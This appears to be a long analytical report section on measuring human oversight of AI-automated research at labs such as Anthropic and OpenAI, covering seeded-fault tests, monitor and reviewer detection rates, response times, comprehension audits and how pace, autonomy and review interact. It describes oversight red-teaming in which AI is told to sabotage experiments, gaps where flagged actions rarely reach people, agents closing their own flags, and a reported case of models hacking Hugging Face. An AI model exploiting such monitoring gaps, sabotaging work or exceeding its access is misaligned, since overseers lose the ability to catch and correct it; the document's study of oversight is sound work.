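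Suppose a codebase has 100 serious bugs. People catch 60, and the automated reviewer would catch 13 of the 40 they miss. Using both catches 73. If the automated reviewer replaces the people, the result depends on how many of their 60 it also catches:

- If it catches 54 of the 60, the total is 67, which is better than people alone.
- If it catches 30 of the 60, the total is 43, which is much worse.

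It would need to catch 47 of the 60 to match people working alone. The one-third figure Anthropic reports covers the other group of bugs. It also comes from a single product, where the faults eventually caused incidents that people noticed. A wrong conclusion about how to train a model might never cause such an incident.

A lab that compares reviewed and unreviewed work could also wrongly conclude that review doesn't help. If it sends its riskiest work to human reviewers, that work may still contain more faults after review than the routine work does. Suppose 10% of the risky pieces start with a fault and reviewers catch half of those faults, which leaves 5%. If 1% of the unreviewed routine pieces have a fault, the reviewed work has five times the fault rate of the routine work, even though review halved its faults.

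To avoid this, the lab could take pieces of work with similar stakes, randomly choose which ones a person reviews, and later have experts examine both groups equally closely. The later examination matters because faults are easier to miss in work that nobody reads, as the example of the flat revert rate showed. This experiment would be reasonable for routine work, but few labs would want to leave risky changes unreviewed for it, and people worried about lost oversight would be especially likely to object.

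Bodkin and colleagues object that defect counts are lagging indicators. By the time a lab notices that serious faults have become more common, some may already be in a trained model. The lab also can't determine from the counts alone how many faults are too many.

### Seeded faults

A lab can get an earlier answer by planting faults itself. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting them across all agent activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. The testers would have to record where they put each fault and remove any that go undetected, so that the test doesn't damage a real model.

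US regulators already require similar tests of people in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results only the testers know, alongside samples from real patients, or face sanctions.

The test should follow each fault through the whole review process. At Anthropic, only about one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a person, so the steps between the flag and the person matter a great deal. Suppose a monitor flags 80 of 100 seeded faults, automated filtering passes eight of these to people, and people recognise all eight. Testing the monitor alone would give a detection rate of 80%, and testing the people alone would give 100%. But people catch only 8% of all the faults, and the lab catches no more than that unless an automated system deals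 with some of the others.

Evidence about these later steps is scarce. In the statement that Pistillo and colleagues quote, Anthropic acknowledges that it hadn't extensively evaluated its human reviewers or the step before them, in which a model writes summaries and then summarises those summaries. Apollo's published tests cover automated reviewers, so they can't fill this gap. Neither company has published results over time showing whether detection improved or worsened as people reviewed a smaller share of the work.

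Pistillo and colleagues also want labs to test the people who approve major decisions. A tester would give them flawed AI proposals and count how many they override. This test would address the main limitation of Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's experiment, because one of the options would be wrong.

Chan and colleagues propose a related test called oversight red-teaming. The lab instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments or manipulate results in an isolated copy of the lab's working environment, and measures how often its oversight systems detect the attempts. This doesn't show how often agents would do these things without being told to. For that, they suggest a log of real incidents, although it would leave out undetected attempts. Catching sabotage may also require different skills from catching an honest mistake, such as the filter that drops short pages, so a lab should test its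 oversight on both.

Seeded-fault tests can make a lab look better at catching faults than it is. People and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues think such tests probably overstate detection in real work. Planting faults also makes them more common, and people who keep finding faults may look harder for the next one. And testers can plant only the kinds of fault they think of, so they won't plant a filter that drops short pages if nobody at the lab realises a filter could do that.

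The results will also be uncertain for rare kinds of fault. If a lab catches 56 of 100 seeded faults, its true detection rate is probably within about ten percentage points of 56%. But if only ten of the faults are severe and it catches seven of them, its true rate for severe faults could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The lab would have to combine results from many rounds of testing to get a useful estimate for the faults it most wants to catch.

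### Time to respond

Catching a fault is less useful if the harm happens before anyone acts. Pistillo and colleagues divide the response time into three parts: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from that review to a fix. In the September 2026 OpenAI incident described earlier, these took 15 minutes, three minutes, and two and a half hours. If OpenAI had reported only how quickly people open flags, the figure would have been three minutes.

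Pistillo and colleagues read OpenAI's documents as saying that its monitor reviews a conversation within about 30 minutes of its end, and that staff should then either decide quickly that a flag is a false alarm or pause the agent within 30 minutes. If this target applied to the September incident, people took about five times too long to stop the run. One incident doesn't show whether responses are getting slower.

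Anthropic reports that reviews "almost always happen within a week" of a transcript's creation, and within a few days early in a model's deployment. A week may be soon enough to notice that agents have developed a bad habit, but it is far too late to stop a break-in. To stop one, Anthropic has to rely on the monitor that screens actions before they are taken, or on people who respond to urgent alerts much faster.

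Average response times can hide dangerous delays. Suppose people deal with 95 of 100 flags in ten minutes each and take 50 hours for each of the other five. The median is ten minutes, and the mean is about two hours and 40 minutes. A useful report would include the slowest cases and separate serious flags from minor ones.

A lab can also shorten its response times without improving oversight, by setting its monitor to flag less or letting agents close flags themselves. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want labs to separately report the flags that agents resolve. Response times don't account for faults that nobody flags, so they mean little without a detection rate from seeded faults.

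If response times suddenly lengthen, a lab may have more flags than its reviewers can handle. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat such a slowdown as a warning that they may need to intervene. This seems reasonable if most of the flags point to real problems, but a badly adjusted monitor could also flood reviewers with false alarms.

### Explaining the work

Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits test people's understanding of their work rather than the work itself. Auditors choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a new dataset, and study its code, results and records without telling the people responsible. They then call those people to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, with too little notice for them to learn everything beforehand. The meeting resembles a thesis defence. People may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.

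The auditors expect the team to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the process the team followed. They expect somewhat less understanding of the findings and their analysis, where people must show they considered the results with appropriate care. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since researchers generally can't. Someone on the team must be able to answer for each important part, but no one person has to know everything.

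In the duplicate-page experiment, an auditor could read the filter's code and then ask the researcher which pages it discards. A researcher who had approved the work from a two-line summary would probably not mention the pages under 200 words. The auditor would then have found a fault, but the audit is meant to show whether anyone on the team could have noticed one.

A team can pass, pass with conditions or fail, and a single critical gap is enough to fail. If a team fails, the lab must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures can suspend the unit's permission to release anything and force the lab to withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

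Bodkin and colleagues see this as an advantage over Chan and colleagues' metrics, which don't specify when a company must stop. They are right, because managers who see a rising defect rate can keep debating what to do about it. But auditors would still have to judge how much understanding is enough, using grading rules that nobody has tried out on a real lab.

No lab has piloted the audits, so we have no results to compare with either reading. OpenAI and Anthropic publish how often people intervene in agents' work, but an intervention doesn't prove that the person understands the work. A researcher might step in because she understands the code, or because the output is obviously wrong. Bodkin and colleagues suggest looking in transcripts for better clues, such as how concrete people's instructions are and how long they spend inspecting the results. They would use these clues to choose what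 to audit, not to decide who understands the work.

People could study just before the meeting to try to pass. The short notice makes this harder, and auditors also look for evidence of what the team understood when it approved the work. Documents from that time would normally help, but they are weaker evidence if an agent wrote them.

The audits could also make researchers scapegoats for systems they can't control. Bodkin and colleagues would hold the whole team responsible and forbid disciplinary action or lower performance ratings for a failure. Those rules would help, but someone whose failure to answer delays a release will still feel to blame.

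The auditors may also have reasons to be lenient. Internal auditors could face pressure not to hold up a release, and external ones may depend on the lab for money or access. As a remedy, Bodkin and colleagues prefer mandatory external audits by people the lab doesn't choose. These could be hard to arrange soon, because few organisations have the expertise and there are only a handful of leading labs for them to work with.

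Some researchers want to automate AI research completely, with no human inspection. If AI review became reliable enough for this, making people explain the work would take time and bring little benefit. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, so people should keep understanding the work until someone does. Their proposal partly accommodates the efficiency argument. Auditors must always hold meetings about contributions chosen at random or to cover every part of the lab, but they can skip other meetings if they conclude that the risk is low and write a short report explaining why.

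A good explanation can still mislead auditors, because it may repeat the agent's arguments. In Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's experiment, 77% of analysts used the agent's earlier arguments in at least one of their own explanations, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% explicitly credited the agent. Mediafax also reports that 52% of those who answered a final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

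An analyst who fluently repeats an agent's argument may well understand it, but her answer doesn't show an auditor whether she would have noticed if the agent had been wrong. The auditor might learn more by asking her to make the best case for the option she rejected.

### What outsiders could verify

All five measurements would be more convincing if outsiders checked the lab's results, which would be much easier for some measurements than for others.

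| Measurement | What an outsider would need | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of high-stakes work | The full list of decisions and the review records | The lab defines "high-stakes" |
| Escaped defects | Records of bugs, repairs and incidents, and experts to re-examine old work | Some faults remain unknown |
| Seeded faults | Permission to plant faults in the lab's work | Reviewers may suspect a test |
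| Time to respond | Timestamps for actions, flags, reviews and fixes | The times leave out unflagged faults |
| Explaining the work | Months of access to the lab's records and staff | Auditors may depend on the lab |

Seeded faults are probably the best outside check. Outsiders who plant the faults know the right answers, so they can count the misses without relying on the lab's own records. They can also time the lab's response. Apollo's work with Anthropic and OpenAI shows that labs will sometimes allow this for automated reviewers, and there is no obvious technical reason they couldn't allow it for human reviewers too.

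Escaped defects are much harder to verify, because an outsider can't tell whether a list is short because the lab has few defects or because it searched for them poorly. Comprehension audits require the most access to staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither commitment includes testing whether people understand the work.

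Access can also turn out to be narrower than planned. Pistillo and colleagues describe METR's November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic as the most extensive independent assessment so far. Even there, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway.

Labs have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. Chan and colleagues rate information about high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive because it can reveal a company's strategy. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide totals. Publishing only totals would protect secrets but could hide a lab that performs badly. If four labs each catch 80% of the same set of seeded faults and a fifth catches 20%, the average is still 68%, which looks fairly respectable.

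Pistillo and colleagues want the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to develop a reporting standard that would include seeded-fault results and response times. They also report that in November 2026 the California Government Operations Agency proposed requiring companies to report automation levels, much as Anthropic already does voluntarily. Automation levels are easier to collect than seeded-fault results and response times.

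Automation levels would show the share of research that agents lead, but not how carefully people review it or how many faults get through. They would still help decide where to look, especially if companies reported them in enough detail. If agents lead 10% of a lab's tasks, they might lead a tenth of the tasks in every project, or every task in a tenth of the projects. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to identify any line of research in which agents lead every task. Nobody on such a project may have done enough of the work to notice a mistake, so it would be a good place to start planting faults.

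## How pace, autonomy and review can move separately

Pace means how fast a lab's research advances, not how much code or text it produces. A lab where people check everything may still advance quickly, and having agents lead every task in a project does not guarantee fast progress. Whether less review makes a lab faster depends on how much time review was taking.

### When review sets the pace

Suppose a person takes eight hours to do a task, and a colleague then spends two hours reviewing the work. If agents take over the task and do it 20 times as fast, it takes them 24 minutes.

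| Who does the work, and how much review it gets | Average time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| A person, with a two-hour review of every task | 8 + 2 = 10 hours | 1 |
| Agents, with a two-hour review of every task | 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 hours | 4.2 |
| Agents, with a two-hour review of one task in ten | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 hours | 16.7 |
| Agents, with no review | 0.4 hours | 25 |

If people review every task, review takes up 2 of the 2.4 hours per task, so even agents that finished instantly would raise this lab's speed-up only from 4.2 to 5. Reviewing one task in ten cuts the average time per task to a quarter of what it is when every task is reviewed. The nine unreviewed tasks take 24 minutes each, while the reviewed one still takes 2.4 hours.

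The Next Web reported that code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic too. A lab in that position has a lot to gain from reviewing less of the kind of work shown in the table.

### When it doesn't

Suppose a task consists of a 120-hour training run followed by a two-hour review. Dropping the review would save less than 2% of the total time. Faster agents wouldn't help much either, because the run would still take 120 hours whoever wrote the code.

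Review can even make this lab faster. If a person spends two hours checking the plan before the run and finds a mistake that would have ruined it, she saves 120 hours of computing. Reviewing every plan saves time overall if she catches such a mistake in more than one plan out of 60.

A lab can also maintain high output while reviewing every task by having many people review at once. An agent that finishes a task every 24 minutes produces two and a half tasks an hour. If each review takes two hours, five reviewers can keep up. The lab then completes as many tasks as it would without review, but each task still takes 2.4 hours from start to approval.

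In practice the lab would need more than five reviewers, because people who are always busy build up a queue. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one reviewer, work that arrives at random and reviews that vary in length:

average time from submission to approval = average review time ÷ (1 − share of the reviewer's time in use)

For a two-hour review, this gives a total time, including the wait, of four hours if the reviewer is busy half the time and 20 hours if she is busy 90% of the time. A manager who keeps reviewers busy for the sake of efficiency can therefore delay work without making the reviews any more careful.

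The delay matters most when each step depends on the one before. Ten experiments in a row take 24 hours if each has to wait for approval, compared with four hours without review, and hiring more reviewers won't shorten the wait. If the agent instead carries on while people review the earlier steps, the experiments take four hours and the last approval comes two hours later. But if a reviewer rejects the third experiment, the agent may have to redo the seven that followed. Little work is lost if the experiments are small, but carrying on before approval is a bad idea if one of them uses a month's computing budget or does something the lab can't undo.

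### From faster tasks to faster research

Speeding up every task by some factor doesn't speed up the research by the same factor, because progress also depends on computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a rough formula for this. It starts from "serial labor acceleration", which means that everyone at the company does everything faster, including thinking and meetings. If labour becomes *x* times as fast and the computing power for experiments stays the same, then:

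speed of AI R&D = *x*^0.55

The post attributes about two thirds of AI progress to this research and one third to larger training runs, which don't speed up when people do. So the overall pace is:

pace = ⅔ × *x*^0.55 + ⅓

If labour becomes four times as fast, the pace rises to about 1.75 times its original level. Doubling the pace requires labour about 5.3 times as fast.

If all of a lab's work resembled the eight-hour task, its pace would be about 1.8 with full review and about 3.5 with one task in ten reviewed. Dropping nine reviews in ten makes the tasks four times as fast but the research only about twice as fast. The exponent is a guess, and 0.3 and 0.7 are also somewhat plausible, according to the post. With those values, the lab's pace would rise by a factor of 1.4 or 2.4. The gain from cutting review is still large, but less than a calculation for one task suggests, and it shrinks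 further if the lab spends much of its time waiting for training runs.

Pace, autonomy and review can therefore combine in several ways. The labs in the next four examples are made up.

### Slow and highly autonomous

At one lab, agents choose the research questions, write the code, run small experiments and recommend which ideas to test in a large training run. People approve those recommendations based on a one-page summary. The agents propose 200 ideas a month, but the lab has enough computing power to test only four of them properly. It adopts about one improvement a month, the same as before it had agents.

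Limited computing power is the most obvious cause of this combination. Pistillo and colleagues cite an interview in which Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, estimated that a lab with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than labs do today. More agents would face the same constraint.

Another cause is that the agents' ideas fail. The Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses. If most projects went this way, a lab could have very autonomous agents and impressive reports while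 its main models improved no faster than before.

A lab can also choose to slow down. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Such a pause lowers the pace without necessarily changing who writes the code, who plans the experiments or who reads the results.

Suppose a government asks labs to report when AI doubles their rate of progress, a threshold Anthropic uses for "dramatic acceleration". The lab in this example would have nothing to report, even though its staff might no longer be able to explain why it is pursuing its current research. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the risk of losing control doesn't depend on very fast progress, because a misaligned agent could influence the next model's training at any pace of progress.

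The slow pace may also end suddenly. If the lab opens a data centre that lets it test 16 ideas a month instead of four, it might adopt four improvements a month instead of one. An alarm on pace would go off only then, when the lab already needed people who understand the agents' research. Training them could take far longer than switching on the new machines.

### Fast and closely reviewed

A second lab's agents complete 1,000 tasks a week, and 50 people review them full-time. Each reviewer spends two hours on each of 20 tasks a week. The researchers still choose the questions and direct the agents closely, so autonomy is fairly low. The lab makes progress twice as fast as before because it has plenty of computing power and its people no longer spend their days writing code.

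An alarm triggered only by full autonomy would miss this lab. In May, METR (2026) raised a similar objection to Anthropic's February risk report, saying the report's argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI R&D was fully automated.

Close review inside the lab also doesn't help outsiders keep up. METR's later investigation of Anthropic, discussed below, ran for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models that the investigation covered. Anthropic finished training one in July, before METR started, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. If progress is twice as fast as before, 11 weeks bring as much of it as 22 weeks used to. Governments would have even more trouble keeping up, because they often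 need longer than 11 weeks to write a rule.

The lab's review may also be less careful than it looks. If it had five reviewers instead of 50, they could still approve all 1,000 tasks by spending 12 minutes on each. The average task would then take 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 hours, the same as if they reviewed only one task in ten for two hours. So a lab that rushes every review can report a 100% review ratio and the same speed as a lab that skips most reviews.

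An outsider could notice the problem by dividing the reviewers' working hours by the number of reviews. Five people working 40 hours a week have 200 hours, or 12 minutes for each of 1,000 reviews. This gives only an average, so the lab would still need to plant faults to find out what its reviewers catch.

### Fast and lightly reviewed

A third lab also has 1,000 tasks a week and five reviewers, but the reviewers spend two hours on each of 100 tasks and leave the rest to automated checks. People who worry about lost oversight usually have this combination in mind, but advocates of efficiency also recommend it, provided the 100 tasks include the ones that could do serious harm.

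If this lab chooses those tasks well, it may have better oversight than the lab whose five reviewers spend 12 minutes on every task, even though both have the same pace and 200 hours of human attention.

A fast pace makes mistakes in this choice more harmful, because it leaves less time to find a fault before other work depends on it. Suppose a fault in the training data takes six months to find. If the lab builds a new model every two months instead of every six, three later models may inherit the fault instead of one. To keep the number at one, the lab would have to find the fault in two months while reading a smaller share of the work.

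A faster pace can also push the lab towards lighter review, because the same five reviewers can read only a smaller share of the output as it grows. This can happen without the agents gaining autonomy, since people could still be assigning each task and deciding what to do next.

### Slow and closely reviewed

A fourth lab has two reviewers, who each spend 40 hours a week reading the agents' work. Its agents could do 1,000 tasks a week, but the lab accepts only the 40 that the reviewers have time to read. The lab might have chosen this limit because it works on something dangerous, or it might be unable to find more people with the right expertise. If review limits its output, eight more reviewers would let it accept five times as much work without lowering its standards.

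A careful lab can also be slow for reasons unrelated to its care. If it spends 120 hours on each training run and two on review, cutting review gives up oversight and saves almost no time. Staff may blame the reviewers because waiting for a colleague is more annoying than waiting for a computer, so the lab should measure how long work waits for people and how long it waits for machines before relaxing its rules.

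This combination gives outsiders the most time to react. It doesn't guarantee good oversight, since two reviewers who don't understand the agents' methods can read slowly and still miss a great deal. It may be hard to sustain. If this lab gets 4.2 times the old speed and a competitor gets 16.7 times on the same kind of task, the lab's managers will be under pressure to change the rules. A lab whose speed depends on training runs faces less of that pressure, because its competitors have to wait for training runs too.

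### More output than progress

Placing real labs in this scheme requires a measure of pace, but many figures that seem to measure it measure output instead. A September 2026 study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the upper figure, each release had more than twice as much coding behind it as before. Measuring pace by coding activity would therefore greatly overestimate how much faster finished products appeared. Releases are a better measure of progress, though still an indirect one, because somebody had to judge the work ready for users.

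Part of such a gap can come from work that nobody would have done without AI. METR (2026) separates "speed" from "value" in a survey of people who use AI tools. Speed is the difference in how long tasks take, and value is what a person's team or managers would consider useful. An agent that makes 30 extra graphs in a minute saves hours over drawing them by hand, but the saving is worth little if nobody needed the graphs. A comparison of speeds can also understate the gain in value, because AI may help people do more valuable tasks.

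Anthropic's own figures from the first half of 2026 also shrink as they get closer to pace:

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Code that the typical engineer merged per day, April–June 2026, compared with 2024 | 8 |
| Output with AI compared with none, by the median estimate of 130 research staff in March 2026 | 4 |
| Pace of progress if labour really were four times as fast, by Redwood Research's formula | 1.75 |
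| Pace of progress if labour were 1.55 times as fast, Redwood Research's own guess | 1.2 |

Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, and expects the real effect in March was somewhat smaller than its staff estimated. The table also mixes different comparisons, since the first row covers engineers over two years and the second compares researchers with and without AI. Still, the increase in code is far larger than any of these estimates of progress, and agents could widen the gap by writing more code for the same result.

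### Anthropic's autonomy and pace

The best-known figure for autonomy is that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI do each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

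Asking Claude to rate its own role is an obvious weakness. Business Today notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. If the rater consistently overestimated AI's role, the 26% figure would be too high. That consistent bias would not easily explain the rise since February, though a change in the rater or the records could.

We can also infer little about speed from the 26%. Suppose it is a share of the time the work used to take. If Claude did its part instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74% of the original time, making it only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, people would also have to do the other 74% about one and a half times as fast. Most of a large acceleration would therefore have to come from work that Claude helps with but doesn't lead.

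In September, Anthropic had not concluded that AI had caused a sustained doubling of its progress. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Together, the two figures looked like a steep rise in autonomy and a much smaller rise in pace.

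In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests partly on an index combining scores from many benchmarks, on which progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

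METR's estimate differs from Anthropic's earlier ones partly because it counted different models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included models Anthropic hadn't released. An alarm based only on public models could therefore go off late. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR thinks Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

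METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI, and Infobae gives the share as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. The share matters for any threshold defined as a doubling *due to AI*. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. METR's lower and upper figures for the pace give 1.24 and 2.6, so Anthropic could be slightly below the threshold, well below it or clearly above it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it.

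Anthropic's 2 November filing with the US securities regulator, made as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, suggests the same. Pistillo and colleagues report that the company said it may soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The statement is a warning rather than a measurement, and companies have legal reasons to warn investors about things that might happen. But it makes the September picture look out of date, or at least likely to change soon.

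Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by making fully autonomous contributions. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and Claude still led less than 1% of the work the following February. So Anthropic's pace had begun to rise before its agents led any significant share of the research, and METR's report doesn't show that autonomy caused the rise. This is probably the clearest real example of pace and autonomy moving separately, although it depends on two measurements with very different methods.

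There are good reasons to doubt the size of the acceleration. METR itself gives two, according to Infobae. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Outsiders also can't check the evidence that Anthropic redacted. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends those redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the research but says it is hard to tell by how much, and he promises a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

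The staff's own estimates don't establish how much AI has sped up progress. The Indian Express reports that employees using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. By Redwood Research's formula, if labour really were 12 times as fast, progress would be almost three times as fast, which is at the top of METR's range. But METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence. They do cast doubt on an earlier Anthropic claim. When staff reported a fourfold gain, the company wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview that doubling its progress would require a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. METR thinks progress has now roughly doubled, though staff report only a 12-fold gain.

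### What the figures can't place

OpenAI has published less about pace. Its figure for November 2026, 5.7 agent workdays per human workday, could mean that each researcher keeps about six agents running all day and gives them new instructions every few minutes, or that she starts a few long jobs in the morning and checks the results the next day. Autonomy would be much higher in the second case, although the ratio is the same. Pistillo and colleagues also point out that it is uncertain how this kind of measure relates to research progress. Redwood Research argues that adding workers in parallel is much less useful than making the existing ones faster.

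OpenAI's success rates, such as 35% for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, are more informative about autonomy. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks of that length had needed human intervention, but that share doesn't show how closely people reviewed the results. OpenAI uses the same list of research tasks as Anthropic but doesn't report automation levels, so it's hard to compare AI autonomy at the two companies.

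| | Pace | Autonomy | Human review of research results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 2 times the earlier rate, possibly 1.3 to 3 | Claude leads 26% of the work | No published figure |
| OpenAI | Not covered by METR's assessment | 5.7 agent workdays per human workday; 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks completed without help | No published figure |

Anthropic is therefore probably a fast lab, but outsiders can't tell how closely its work is reviewed. The 50 transcripts that people read each week cover only safety review. About 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI R&D in one July week went to safety work, but that share is a poor measure of review because much safety research needs little computing power and human review needs almost none.

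It is also unclear whether reviewing less made Anthropic faster. METR saw no strong evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would hold back progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this, and its list doesn't include human review. If review had been taking up most of the time, relaxing it could explain part of the acceleration. Better agents could also explain part of it, even if people reviewed as carefully as before. To distinguish these explanations, Anthropic would have to publish how long its research is delayed waiting for human review and how that has changed since October 2025.
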